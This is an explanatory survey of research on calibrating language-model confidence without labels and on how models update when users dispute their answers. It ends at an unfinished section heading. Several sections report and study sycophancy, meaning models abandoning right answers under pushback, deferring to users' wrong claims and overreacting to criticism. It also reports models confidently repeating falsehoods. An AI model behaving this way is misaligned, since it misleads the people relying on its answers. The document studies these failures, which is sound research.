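P(True) is often better calibrated than stated confidence, but computing it for every question takes a lot of compute. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) introduces SECL, a method that trains a model to state a confidence closer to its own P(True). The training runs only when the questions appear to have changed.

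SECL looks for a change in the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. If $H_s$ is the entropy on question $s$ and $\bar{H}_t$ is the average so far, SECL computes

$$m_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\bigl(H_s - \bar{H}_t - 0.05\bigr)$$

and raises an alarm when this sum has climbed more than 3 above its lowest value so far. A run of questions with unusually high entropy sets it off. The alarm starts a burst of training on the next 50 questions.

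For each of these, the model answers and states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, where each digit stands for a ten-point range. SECL averages the midpoints of the ranges, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to its digit. If the model assigns 60% to "9" and 40% to "8", the stated confidence $c$ is 91%.

A frozen copy of the original model then supplies P(True) for the answer and for some alternatives. These are the other options in a multiple-choice question, or four plausible answers that the model writes itself. The comparison matters because models tend to rate almost any answer they see as true. SECL takes the answer's share of the total,

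$$c^* = \frac{P(a)^{1/\tau}}{P(a)^{1/\tau} + \sum_k P(d_k)^{1/\tau}},$$

where $P(a)$ is P(True) for the answer, $P(d_k)$ is P(True) for each alternative, and $\tau$ is a temperature. With $\tau = 1$, an answer rated 0.9 against alternatives rated 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.45. (The paper also prints a version with $e^{P/\tau}$ in place of the powers. With four alternatives and the $\tau$ of 3 used for the largest model, that version could never exceed 0.26, which doesn't fit the results.)

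If $c$ and $c^*$ fall in the same range or in neighbouring ones, SECL leaves the model alone. Otherwise it sets a target halfway towards $c^*$, counting at most 15 points of the gap:

$$\hat{c} = c + 0.5 \times \text{clip}(c^* - c,\,-0.15,\,0.15).$$

In the example, the target is 83.5%. SECL then trains the model for three passes to reduce the squared distance between $c$ and $\hat{c}$. It changes only a small set of added weights, about 0.01% to 0.02% of the model's size. These changes accumulate over the stream. When Hedna and colleagues reset them after every question, calibration became worse than with no training.

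They tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on a stream of 2,000 questions. The stream had 500 questions each from grade-school mathematics, an academic exam, school science and a set about common misconceptions, in that order. The last column shows the normalised P(True), which is $c^*$ computed for every question.

| Model | Questions trained on | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after | AUROC of normalised P(True) |
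| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 26% | 0.170, 0.050 | 0.510, 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13% | 0.225, 0.083 | 0.684, 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 6% | 0.256, 0.056 | 0.558, 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 8% | 0.251, 0.110 | 0.600, 0.521 | 0.675 |

SECL reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 56% to 78%. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, so the models made about as many errors as before. On all four models, SECL had a lower ECE than the P(True) signal it learned from.

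But the models did not get better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell on three of the four, and on every model it ended below that of normalised P(True). A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.250 for Gemma and 0.223 for Phi, both better than SECL's 0.254 and 0.251. On the two Llama models, SECL beat the constant by 0.003 and 0.007. So the training mostly taught the models the right average level of confidence, which is still useful when nobody knows their accuracy.

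SECL uses no labels while it runs, but its set-up seems to have needed them. The temperature $\tau$ differs from model to model, and the chosen value is always the one with the lowest ECE among the five reported, which can't be computed without labels. For Llama 3.1-8B, a $\tau$ of 0.7 instead of 3 would have given a training signal with an ECE of 0.234, slightly worse than that of the model's original stated confidence.

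The gains also depended on the stream of questions. When the four subjects came in reverse order, ECE fell by 60% for the smaller Llama model but only 16% for the larger one. On a stream of 4,000 questions, Phi's ECE rose from 0.192 to 0.259. For a fifth model, Qwen 2.5-3B, normalised P(True) was no better calibrated than stated confidence at any temperature, so SECL had no better-calibrated signal to train it on.

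### Deciding when to stop reasoning

A reasoning model often reaches the right answer and then keeps checking it for pages. In *Online Reasoning Calibration*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a probe to decide when the model can stop. Their method, ORCA, updates the probe's weights during each chain of reasoning and resets them for the next problem.

After each step of reasoning, the probe computes a score $s_t = \sigma(W\cdot\phi_t + b)$ from the average activation $\phi_t$. If the score reaches a threshold, the reasoning stops and the current answer stands. Otherwise, ORCA updates the probe as though the current attempt were wrong, by taking a gradient step to reduce the loss $(s_t - 0)^2$. ORCA makes this update without access to the right answer, so it sometimes treats a correct attempt as wrong.

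The algebra shows why this can still help. For the simplest version of the probe, the update changes the weights by

$$W \leftarrow W - 2\eta\,s_t^2(1-s_t)\,\phi_t,$$

which lowers the next step's log-odds in proportion to $\phi_t\cdot\phi_{t+1}$, apart from a small change in $b$. This product is large when the next step resembles the current one. More of the same reasoning therefore gets a lower and lower score, while a step with quite different activations loses much less. The probe becomes a detector of novelty.

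Novelty alone is poor evidence that an answer is right, because mistakes can be new too. Zhou and colleagues address this with *meta-training*. Before release, they ran the probe through complete solutions with the same kind of updates, and adjusted its starting weights so that scores would be low before the first right answer and high from then on. The starting weights therefore allow for the downward push that follows, and favour the kind of change that tends to come with a right answer.

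They choose the threshold on separate calibration problems. They start with a strict threshold and lower it as long as a statistical test shows that the reasoning would stop too early on fewer than 10% of problems. The final threshold keeps this risk at or below 10% with 95% probability if the calibration and test problems are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely, as when all of them are drawn at random from one pool. The guarantee still holds when the probe is updated within a problem, because the test covers the whole procedure, including the updates.

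In the main experiments, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning, and the probe read Qwen2.5-32B's activations on that text. The table compares a fixed probe with the version of ORCA that first compresses the activations. An error means stopping before the right answer appears.

| Questions | Steps saved, fixed probe | Steps saved, ORCA | Errors, fixed probe | Errors, ORCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
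| Same mix as in calibration | 38.0% | 41.4% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 24.8% | 67.0% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 64.3% | 66.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% |

The guarantee covers only the first row. The other two rows involve new kinds of question that the calibration problems don't represent, so their error rates are only observed results. The result on MATH-500 was excellent, with far more computation saved for slightly more errors. On the science questions, errors were twice the intended rate, and the simpler version of ORCA reached an error rate of 30%.

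These probes were trained on solutions already marked right or wrong. A second kind was trained to predict whether the current answer matched the one at the end of the reasoning, so it didn't need marked solutions. It saved 63.7% of steps on MATH-500, compared with 23.9% for a fixed probe trained the same way.

It is less clear how much the updates in use contribute. Without meta-training, savings on the familiar questions dropped from 41.4% to 25.4%, and turning off the updates as well reduced them to 17.3%. But Zhou and colleagues don't report savings for a meta-trained probe with its updates turned off. For the simpler version, savings stayed between 46.1% and 46.3% when the size of the updates was changed a hundredfold. Most of the improvement may come from meta-training.

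### Learning from agreement between answers

Agreement among repeated answers is another signal that needs no labels, but sampling many answers to every question is slow. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* introduces BASC, which needs only two answers per question while it learns and one afterwards.

Let $S$ be the chance that a new answer to the same question would match the first. A single second answer reveals only a match ($B=1$) or a mismatch ($B=0$), which says little about $S$ for that question. Averaged over all questions with the same raw confidence $u$, though, the two are equal:

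$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid u] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid u].$$

Suppose a hundred first answers have a token probability of about 0.9, and the second answer matches the first in seventy of them. BASC then maps 0.9 to 70%. To map every score, it fits a step function that never decreases, merging neighbouring groups wherever a higher score goes with less agreement.

The researchers tested BASC on 36 combinations of reasoning models and question sets, using 400 unlabelled questions to fit each map. The map lowered the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069, while a comparable method that used correctness labels reached 0.051. AUROC barely changed, from 0.655 to 0.647. A second version, which first trains a classifier on the model's activations to predict agreement, had an ECE of 0.083 and an AUROC of 0.685. Sampling a hundred answers to each test question did not lower ECE further (0.090)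 but raised AUROC to 0.836, so using a single answer loses much of the information about which questions the model is unsure of.

BASC doesn't update itself in use, but an operator can refit it to a new subject by collecting pairs of answers to the new questions, without asking anyone which answers are right.

Its guarantee concerns agreement, however, and not correctness. If $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and $C$ is the confidence BASC gives, then

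$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|.$$

More unlabelled questions shrink the first term on the right, but halving its proven bound takes more than 64 times as many. The second term is the gap between how often answers repeat and how often they are right, and adding unlabelled questions does not reduce it. The gap depends on the subject. Even with a hundred samples per question, agreement had an ECE of 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on factual questions.

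Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, train the language model itself on agreement among its answers. They sample 32 answers to each unlabelled question, reward the most common answer as though it were right, and reward each stated confidence for being close to the share of samples with that answer. They started with a Qwen3-8B model that had learned calibrated confidence on mathematics through the RLCR method described earlier. On factual questions taken from web searches, its ECE fell from 0.730 to 0.290 and its AUROC rose from 0.658 to 0.863. The rise in AUROC matters because accuracy rose only from 12.6% to 15.0%, and a model that is usually wrong can lower its ECE just by stating low confidence on every question. But they trained and tested on the same questions, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do on later questions about the same subjects.

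When a model is trained on agreement among its answers, rewarding the most common answer makes it more common, which raises its confidence target. This loop can continue until the model gives the same wrong answer every time with confidence near 100%. To slow the loop, Zhang and colleagues take the targets from a running average of earlier answers, to which each pass over the questions contributes only 1%. If an answer's share jumps from 60% to 100%, its next target is 60.4%.

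In SECL, agreement worked badly as a training target. When Hedna and colleagues used it in place of P(True) on the smaller Llama model, ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.432. They attribute this to agreement being an overconfident signal. But agreement by itself had an ECE of only 0.093 on the same questions, so the training must have added much of the error.

### A falsehood the model always repeats

A model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia in every sample. When asked whether this answer is correct, it might put 0.95 on "True", while its ratings of the alternatives add up to 0.05.

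With $\tau = 1$, SECL's normalised P(True) is 95%. If the model states 90% confidence, SECL detects no disagreement and does nothing. If it states 70%, SECL sets a target of 77.5%, which raises the model's confidence in a false answer. The training might not even start, because the alarm responds only to rising entropy, and a subject in which the model is firmly wrong may well have low entropy.

In BASC, the second answer matches the first. Suppose this answer shares its raw confidence with many others that also never vary, and 85% of them are right. BASC gives them all 100%, which is 15 points too high. Zhang and colleagues' method also has a target of 100% for this answer. Their theorem does not rule out this error, because it shows only that their training objective differs from the ideal one by at most twice the average gap between an answer's share of the samples and its chance of being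 right. For Sydney, that gap is as large as it can be.

ORCA can't correct the answer either. If the probe is trained on agreement with the final answer, every step that gives "Sydney" counts as a success, so the probe learns to stop at once. A probe trained on correctness should ideally never reach its threshold, but the reasoning then runs to its limit and returns "Sydney" anyway. Zhou and colleagues exclude problems that the model never solves from their error rate, because no stopping rule could have produced a right answer. This is a fair way to grade a stopping rule, but it means that the 2.1% error rate on MATH-500 is not the share of wrong answers a user would see.

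Real models do make such errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error *self-consistent* if the model's preferred answer is wrong and fifteen sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of other kinds.

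Written reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, but two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 0.379 to 0.509.

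*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's answers were wrong 48% of the time (plausible range 40% to 56%) even when at least 80% of the samples agreed. Althoubi points out that the runs came from students on a graduate course and that nobody logged the exact model versions, so the figure is rough.

Asking the model whether its answer is true catches some of these errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues measured how well several signals separate self-consistent errors from right answers in four models. A measure based on agreement had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, which is almost true by definition, since self-consistent errors are the ones that never vary. P(True) did better, at 0.53 to 0.75, but it had reached 0.67 to 0.85 on other errors. So a model doesn't always rate its repeated wrong answers as true, but when it does, as with Sydney,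 both signals fail.

SECL's results on common misconceptions show that a signal can distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when the stated confidence trained on it does not. For the smaller Llama model, normalised P(True) had an AUROC of 0.818 on these questions, where the alternatives included the right answer. After SECL, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.454, worse than chance, although its ECE fell from 0.372 to 0.068. The AUROCs for Gemma and Phi also ended below chance.

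### What the model's own signals can correct

These methods work when different measures of a model's confidence differ and training uses the more reliable one as the target. For example, a model might say it is 95% confident in an answer but give five different answers when sampled repeatedly. The spread of its samples is evidence that it is overconfident, and training can lower its stated confidence.

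Methods that adjust confidence without knowing the right answers can't correct an error that all their signals share. If a law changes but the model isn't updated, its sampled answers, P(True) and activations stay the same, so any confidence computed from them is as out of date as a calibration map fitted on old verdicts about its answers.

The activations may still contain traces of a repeated falsehood, but finding them requires labelled answers. Probes that Tan, Sun and colleagues trained on answers marked right or wrong had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. Adding the activations of a second model as it read the same answers raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. The second model adds evidence that the first lacks because different models often make different errors. Llama 3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent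 one. However, the two models will agree on any mistake that both have learned.

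## Confidence when a user disputes an answer

If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a user replies "No, it's Canberra," the reply is evidence that the model's own signals didn't include. But users make mistakes, so an objection should lower the model's confidence only as far as the user's reliability justifies. When that reliability is known, Bayes' rule gives the correct reduction, and researchers have compared it with how models change their confidence. The change lasts only for the conversation, because the model's weights stay the same.

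### How far a correction should move confidence

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a model answers A with 80% confidence. A user who is right 70% of the time on such questions says B. Either A is correct and the user is wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or B is correct and the user is right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. These are the only two cases in which the user says B, so the model's confidence in A should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%.

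In general, if the model's confidence is $p$ and the user is right with probability $r$,

$$P(A \mid \text{user says } B) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)\,r}.$$

If the user is right 90% of the time, the formula gives A a 31% probability of being correct, so the model should switch to B with 69% confidence. The probability is exactly 50% when the user's reliability $r$ equals the model's initial confidence $p$. With two options, the model should therefore change its answer only if $r$ is greater than $p$.

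Agreement from the user who is right 70% of the time would raise the model's confidence from 80% to 90%. This 10-point rise is smaller than the 17-point fall after disagreement, although the user is equally reliable in both cases. A stronger reaction to disagreement than to agreement is therefore a bias only when it exceeds what Bayes' rule implies.

The formula also assumes that each statement is new evidence. If the same user says B twice more without giving a reason, confidence in A should stay at 63%. A model that counted all three statements as independent would lower its confidence to 24%.

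Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, point out that in ordinary conversation neither the user's reliability nor the model's initial confidence is usually known. They treat Bayes' rule as a standard for judging updates and don't assume that models follow it. They also judge an update by the evidence available at the time, so a model that follows a reliable source has updated properly even if the source turns out to be wrong in that case.

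### What "Are you sure?" should do

A bare "Are you sure?" names no other answer. It is evidence of an error only if people ask it more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

$$\frac{P(\text{asks} \mid \text{right answer})}{P(\text{asks} \mid \text{wrong answer})}.$$

The same three words can therefore justify very different changes in confidence. The table assumes a starting confidence of 80% and uses invented rates for how often people ask.

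| Who asks | Asks after wrong answers | Asks after right answers | New confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who usually spots errors | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| Someone with a vague sense of what is wrong | 30% | 15% | 67% |
| Someone who asks every time | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| A teacher who mostly tests right answers | 10% | 20% | 89% |

Even at 40% confidence, the model shouldn't necessarily change its answer. On an open question, the other 60% may be spread over many alternatives, each less likely than the original. It is often better to keep the answer and state a lower confidence, or to check the work again, which can produce evidence that the question didn't contain.

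Most experiments send a challenge after every answer, as in the third row, so the challenge carries no information about whether the answer is right, and the model's confidence ideally shouldn't change. But a model can't tell from one message which kind of person sent it. If real users mostly challenge wrong answers, a model that has learned to lower its confidence when challenged will serve them well but still look too easily swayed in these experiments.

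*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) challenged models' answers with eleven prompts, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." More aggressive wording made models give way more often. This is reasonable only to the extent that people are more often right when they are more forceful.

### Seeing its own answer

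Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, avoided the problem of unknown reliability by stating the adviser's accuracy in the prompt. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice supported the first answer, opposed it, or was blank. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set both its answer and its accuracy.

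The researchers also varied whether the second prompt showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Since the model has no memory outside the prompt, hiding the answer leaves it no record of that answer, which is impossible with human subjects. They still had the model's original confidence, which they read from the probabilities of the two options and corrected with temperature scaling. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations of these conditions.

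The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and it received no advice. People show a similar *choice-supportive bias*, a tendency to value an option more because they have chosen it.

The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the value from Bayes' rule, on average.

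| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Supporting | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposing | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Without advice, seeing its own answer made the model 21 points too confident, even though it had learned nothing new. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice left its confidence 30 points too low. Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. In the example above, a fall 2.58 times as large as it should be would take the model from 80% to 37% instead of 63%.

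The answers show the same overreaction. Under Bayes' rule, a model should switch answers only if its initial confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. With advisers who were right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, Gemma switched more often than not until its initial confidence exceeded 77%, 92% and 96% respectively, when its initial answer was hidden. It overreacted even to the 50% adviser, whose advice on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss.

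In an ordinary chat, a model can see its earlier answer, so both biases act at once. They largely cancelled for Gemma (bottom right cell of the table) but not for GPT-4o, whose confidence ended 25 points below the Bayesian value. When GPT-4o saw both its own answer and opposing advice, it changed its answer in 84% of cases. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed its answer less often when it could see it (18.1% of the time, against 42.6% when it couldn't), but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence because they had no access to its probabilities.

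The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model. Gemma then changed the answer about as often when it was shown (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%). This fits the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in the chat format. Simple copying of the visible answer doesn't explain the bias. When the researchers replaced Gemma's answer on a trivially easy task with a wrong one, Gemma changed it in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its real answer.

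The exact size of the overreaction is less certain, because the researchers fitted the temperature on first answers and also applied it to second answers, where the model's probabilities may need a different correction. This problem affects the switching thresholds less, since they depend only on the model's initial confidence and its final answer.

### Newer models

Experiments from October 2026 tested related behaviour in much newer models, with users as well as other sources. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model gives way to a user's mistaken belief, and they often attribute it to training that rewards models for pleasing people.

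Shapira and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. They gave the models exam questions they normally answered correctly, along with a claim from a source, such as a user, an expert or a reference work, that a plausible wrong option was right. The models adopted that option more often when the source's stated past accuracy was higher, which is the direction Bayes' rule requires. They also followed experts and reference works more often than users. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference to how often it followed the user. This is evidence against the idea that models give in only to please their audience, at least on factual questions.

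Models differ widely in how readily they update. In another test, half of the suggestions corrected a wrong answer and half opposed a right one. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions and 98% of those from sources described as trustworthy, while Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most suggestions from sources it had reason to trust. These rates alone don't show which model updates better, because a model that is more confident in its answers should change them less often.

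Instructions not to be sycophantic created a similar trade-off within each model. They mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less likely to accept reliable sources, and the reductions in deference to users and to reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87. Shapira and colleagues then selected 1,000 weights in Llama 3.1 8B solely for their role in giving way to users and set them to zero. The model's general performance hardly changed, but it accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, including ones that would have made its answers right.

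Training could reward models for updating by the right amount instead of penalising all agreement. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer updates consistent with Bayes' rule and reported that both sycophancy and the distance from Bayesian updates fell.

An opposing opinion and a challenge that offers no opinion also seem to test different things. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same conversations with and without a line of pushback to exclude answers that would have changed anyway. When ten commercial models were ranked by how far each kind of pushback moved them on moral questions, the two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.01). An opposing opinion changed GPT-5 mini's verdict in an extra 38.1% of cases, but a mild challenge did so in an extra 4.7%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1% and 21.7%.

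The results also agree with one part of the Bayesian standard. An opinion's effect was about 40 percentage points larger when a model's 21 repeated answers to a question were divided than when they all agreed. Even when all 21 agreed, an opinion led Sonnet 5 to change its verdict in an extra 17.5% of cases.

Pushback could be useful on arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections. Of those replies, 85% to 94% ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without redoing the calculation, and an opposing opinion made it abandon right answers more often than wrong ones. Counting only how often answers change would not distinguish these two behaviours. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fanous and others that classed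 58.2% of its cases as sycophantic, although right answers became wrong in only 14.7%.

Models can also follow bad advice even when they can check it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to navigate a map that showed all of its rewards. Misleading advice cut GPT-4.1-mini's success rate by 13.54 percentage points and Command A's by 18.75, compared with no advice.

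### Measuring calibration turn by turn

A model that changes its answer can remain calibrated if its confidence in the new answer is accurate. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this with *ECE@T*, the expected calibration error computed only over the answers given at turn $T$ of a conversation. Errors from different turns can cancel when the answers are pooled. If a model always states 70% confidence but is right 80% of the time at the first turn and 60% at the second, the ECE over an equal number of answers from both turns is 0, even though ECE@1 and ECE@2 are both 0.10.

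The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions from three collections and replied to its answers with a randomly chosen objection. Some objections only expressed doubt, such as "Are you certain about that?" Others were insults, appeals to what most people think, or suggestions of a different answer. The researchers measured confidence as the average token probability of the answer. After the objection, expected calibration error (ECE) was 19.98 percentage points higher on trivia questions, 14.24 on science questions and 10.30 on questions from web searches, though the paper's table implies 10.85 for the last. Far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but token probabilities did not fall to match the drop in accuracy.

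The researchers sent their adversarial objections whether the first answer was right or wrong, and the alternatives they suggested were not meant to correct errors. The study therefore shows that empty or misleading pressure can harm calibration, but not that sincere corrections do. The prompt also limited every answer to a phrase of one to four words, which left no room for the written recalculation that helped Sonnet 4.6.

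*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested a user's objection separately from the answer the user proposes. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and then received different replies to the same first answers.

| User's reply | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | 57% |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 | 30% |
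| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |

The bare objection halved the model's accuracy. A true correction raised accuracy by more than 23 percentage points, but mainly because the model tended to accept whatever answer the user gave. It fixed 70% of its errors when the user stated the right answer, but it also abandoned 65% of its right answers when the user stated a wrong one.

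Whether calibration gets worse after a user disputes an answer depends on the measure of confidence. Tran applied four measures to the same conversations, before and after the user objected and proposed a wrong answer.

| Measure | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 0.220, 0.203 | 0.852, 0.862 |
| Probe trained on first answers | 0.118, 0.260 | 0.848, 0.649 |
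| Token probability | 0.230, 0.411 | 0.852, 0.630 |
| Stated confidence | 0.497, 0.375 | 0.564, 0.729 |

P(True) held up best after the objection. Token probability became a much worse guide, partly because it rises when a model repeats words already in the conversation. The ECE of stated confidence fell, but this wasn't a good sign, because the model's accuracy dropped along with its confidence and it stayed underconfident by about 30 points.

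Even the direction of the change is uncertain for stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on the same trivia collection and found that its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.436 to 0.582. The two studies asked for confidence in different ways and used different objections, so a result from one way of asking may not apply to another.

Confidence also failed to track accuracy when the user objected and gave the right answer. The model's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, but its stated confidence fell by 15 points and its P(True) barely changed.

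### A separate target for each turn

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, MTCal, is a small probe that reads the language model's activations and gives a confidence for each answer in a conversation. To train it, the researchers first sort the answers at each turn into bins by token probability. The target for every answer is the accuracy of its bin at that turn. If answers with a token probability of about 90% are right 85% of the time at the first turn but only 55% after an objection, the targets are 0.85 and 0.55. The probe minimises the squared distance between these targets and its own confidence:

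$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t (c_{it} - a_{it})^2,$$

where $c_{it}$ is the probe's confidence at turn $t$ of conversation $i$, $a_{it}$ is the accuracy of the answer's bin, $T_i$ is the number of turns in the conversation, and $N$ is the number of conversations.

The probe removed most of the extra error. The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Questions | ECE@1, token probability | ECE@2, token probability | ECE@2, MTCal |
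| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.064 | 0.264 | 0.023 |
| Science | 0.073 | 0.216 | 0.064 |
| Web searches | 0.241 | 0.350 | 0.061 |

It is less clear whether MTCal identifies which answers are wrong. All answers in the same bin at the same turn have the same target, so the targets contain no information beyond the turn and the token probability. Zhang and colleagues report no AUROC. The probe's Brier scores over whole conversations were between 0.200 and 0.228 for Llama, while a constant confidence of 50% always scores 0.25. A separate Platt map for each turn might produce much of the same improvement, but Zhang and colleagues don't report testing one.

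MTCal was also trained on objections that were sent whether or not the answer was right. If users mostly object to real errors, then when the model keeps its answer after an objection, confidence in that answer should fall more than it did in training. The probe would then need new judgments of whether answers are right, taken from real conversations.

*ConfChat* uses the probe's confidence to choose the answer itself. At each step, it takes the five tokens that the model considers most likely and gives each a score of

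$$s = 0.4\,p + 0.6\,c,$$

where $p$ is the token's probability and $c$ is MTCal's confidence if the model were to use it. After the first turn, ConfChat scores candidates twice, once with only the original question as context and once with the user's objection included. It adds the two scores for any token that is a candidate in both contexts.

Suppose each city is a single token, and the model first gives "Canberra" a score of 0.76 and "Sydney" 0.26. After the user objects, the scores are 0.48 and 0.54. The model would switch to "Sydney" on the new scores alone, but adding the old and new scores gives 1.24 for "Canberra" and 0.80 for "Sydney", so it keeps "Canberra".

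In the experiments, ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average and kept accuracy fairly stable through later objections. But its rule can block a true correction. If the right answer wasn't among the first five candidates, it gets only one score, which can't exceed 1, so a wrong first answer with a total of 1.24 would beat the right one however reliable the user was. Zhang and colleagues tested ConfChat against misleading pressure, where resistance helps, so their results don't show how often this would happen with sincere corrections.

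### Losing track of who said what

To weigh a user's claim correctly, a model has to know that the claim came from the user. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested this with pairs of words in six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. For some pairs, the user supplied both words and the model repeated the second, while for others the model supplied the second word itself. The model then had to say where the second word had come from.

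When asked straight after a single pair, the models recognised their own words every time. When asked only after a list of pairs, they recognised 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's. Random guessing would get 50% of each, so the models strongly tended to attribute words to the user. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs.

Telling the models after each reply whether they were right brought both figures to about 57%. The feedback removed the tendency to credit the user, but the average over the two kinds of word stayed at 57%. Results varied widely between models. Gemma 3 12B, for example, began to swap the two labels systematically, which lowered its score even though it could still partly tell the words apart.

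The models' confidence did not help identify these errors. In the single-pair tests, the models were more confident when they were right. After a list, their average confidence in right and wrong replies differed by 0.001 on a six-point scale. Longer lists also made the models more likely to misreport the user's word.

Such a mistake can make a model count its own guess as evidence. Suppose it answers A with 80% confidence, later mistakes that answer for the user's, and considers the user 70% reliable. Bayes' rule would then raise its confidence to about 90% without any new information. The word-pair test doesn't show how often this happens with factual answers, and Ranjan and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models.

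Models may also get worse at updating their beliefs as an interaction continues. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared changes in models' beliefs during games of incomplete information with the changes Bayes' rule predicted. In early rounds, beliefs read from inside the models followed the rule much more closely than the beliefs the models stated. Over longer games, the models' updates moved further from the rule.

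## Learning lasting lessons from user corrections

A user who tells a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, may get correct answers for the rest of the conversation. The next user who asks will still get "Sydney", because the correction changed nothing outside that conversation.

For a correction to help the next user, a system has to decide separately whether the message is a correction, whether it is right and which future questions it covers. The system then has to save the lesson, either in the model's weights or in an external store that it searches when a new question arrives.

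| | A fact | A preference | A mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's message | "It's Canberra, not Sydney" | "Give me distances in kilometres" | "It's Sydney, not Canberra" |
| Was the model's answer wrong? | Yes | No | No |
| Future questions covered | Anyone's questions that depend on Australia's capital | This user's questions about distance | None |
| Where the lesson belongs | Weights or a shared store | This user's own settings | Nowhere |
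| Outcome label for the old answer | Wrong | Right | Right |

The bottom row matters for calibration because a system that treats every objection as an error would record three wrong answers here instead of one, and would lower its confidence too far. If it also learned all three lessons, it would fix one answer, give every user distances in kilometres and replace a right answer with a wrong one.

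A document or a test can settle whether the user is right. Otherwise, agreement among independent users helps. If a model is 90% confident in one of two options, and three users who are each right 70% of the time independently choose the other, its confidence should fall to 41% under Bayes' rule.

### Rules in an outside store

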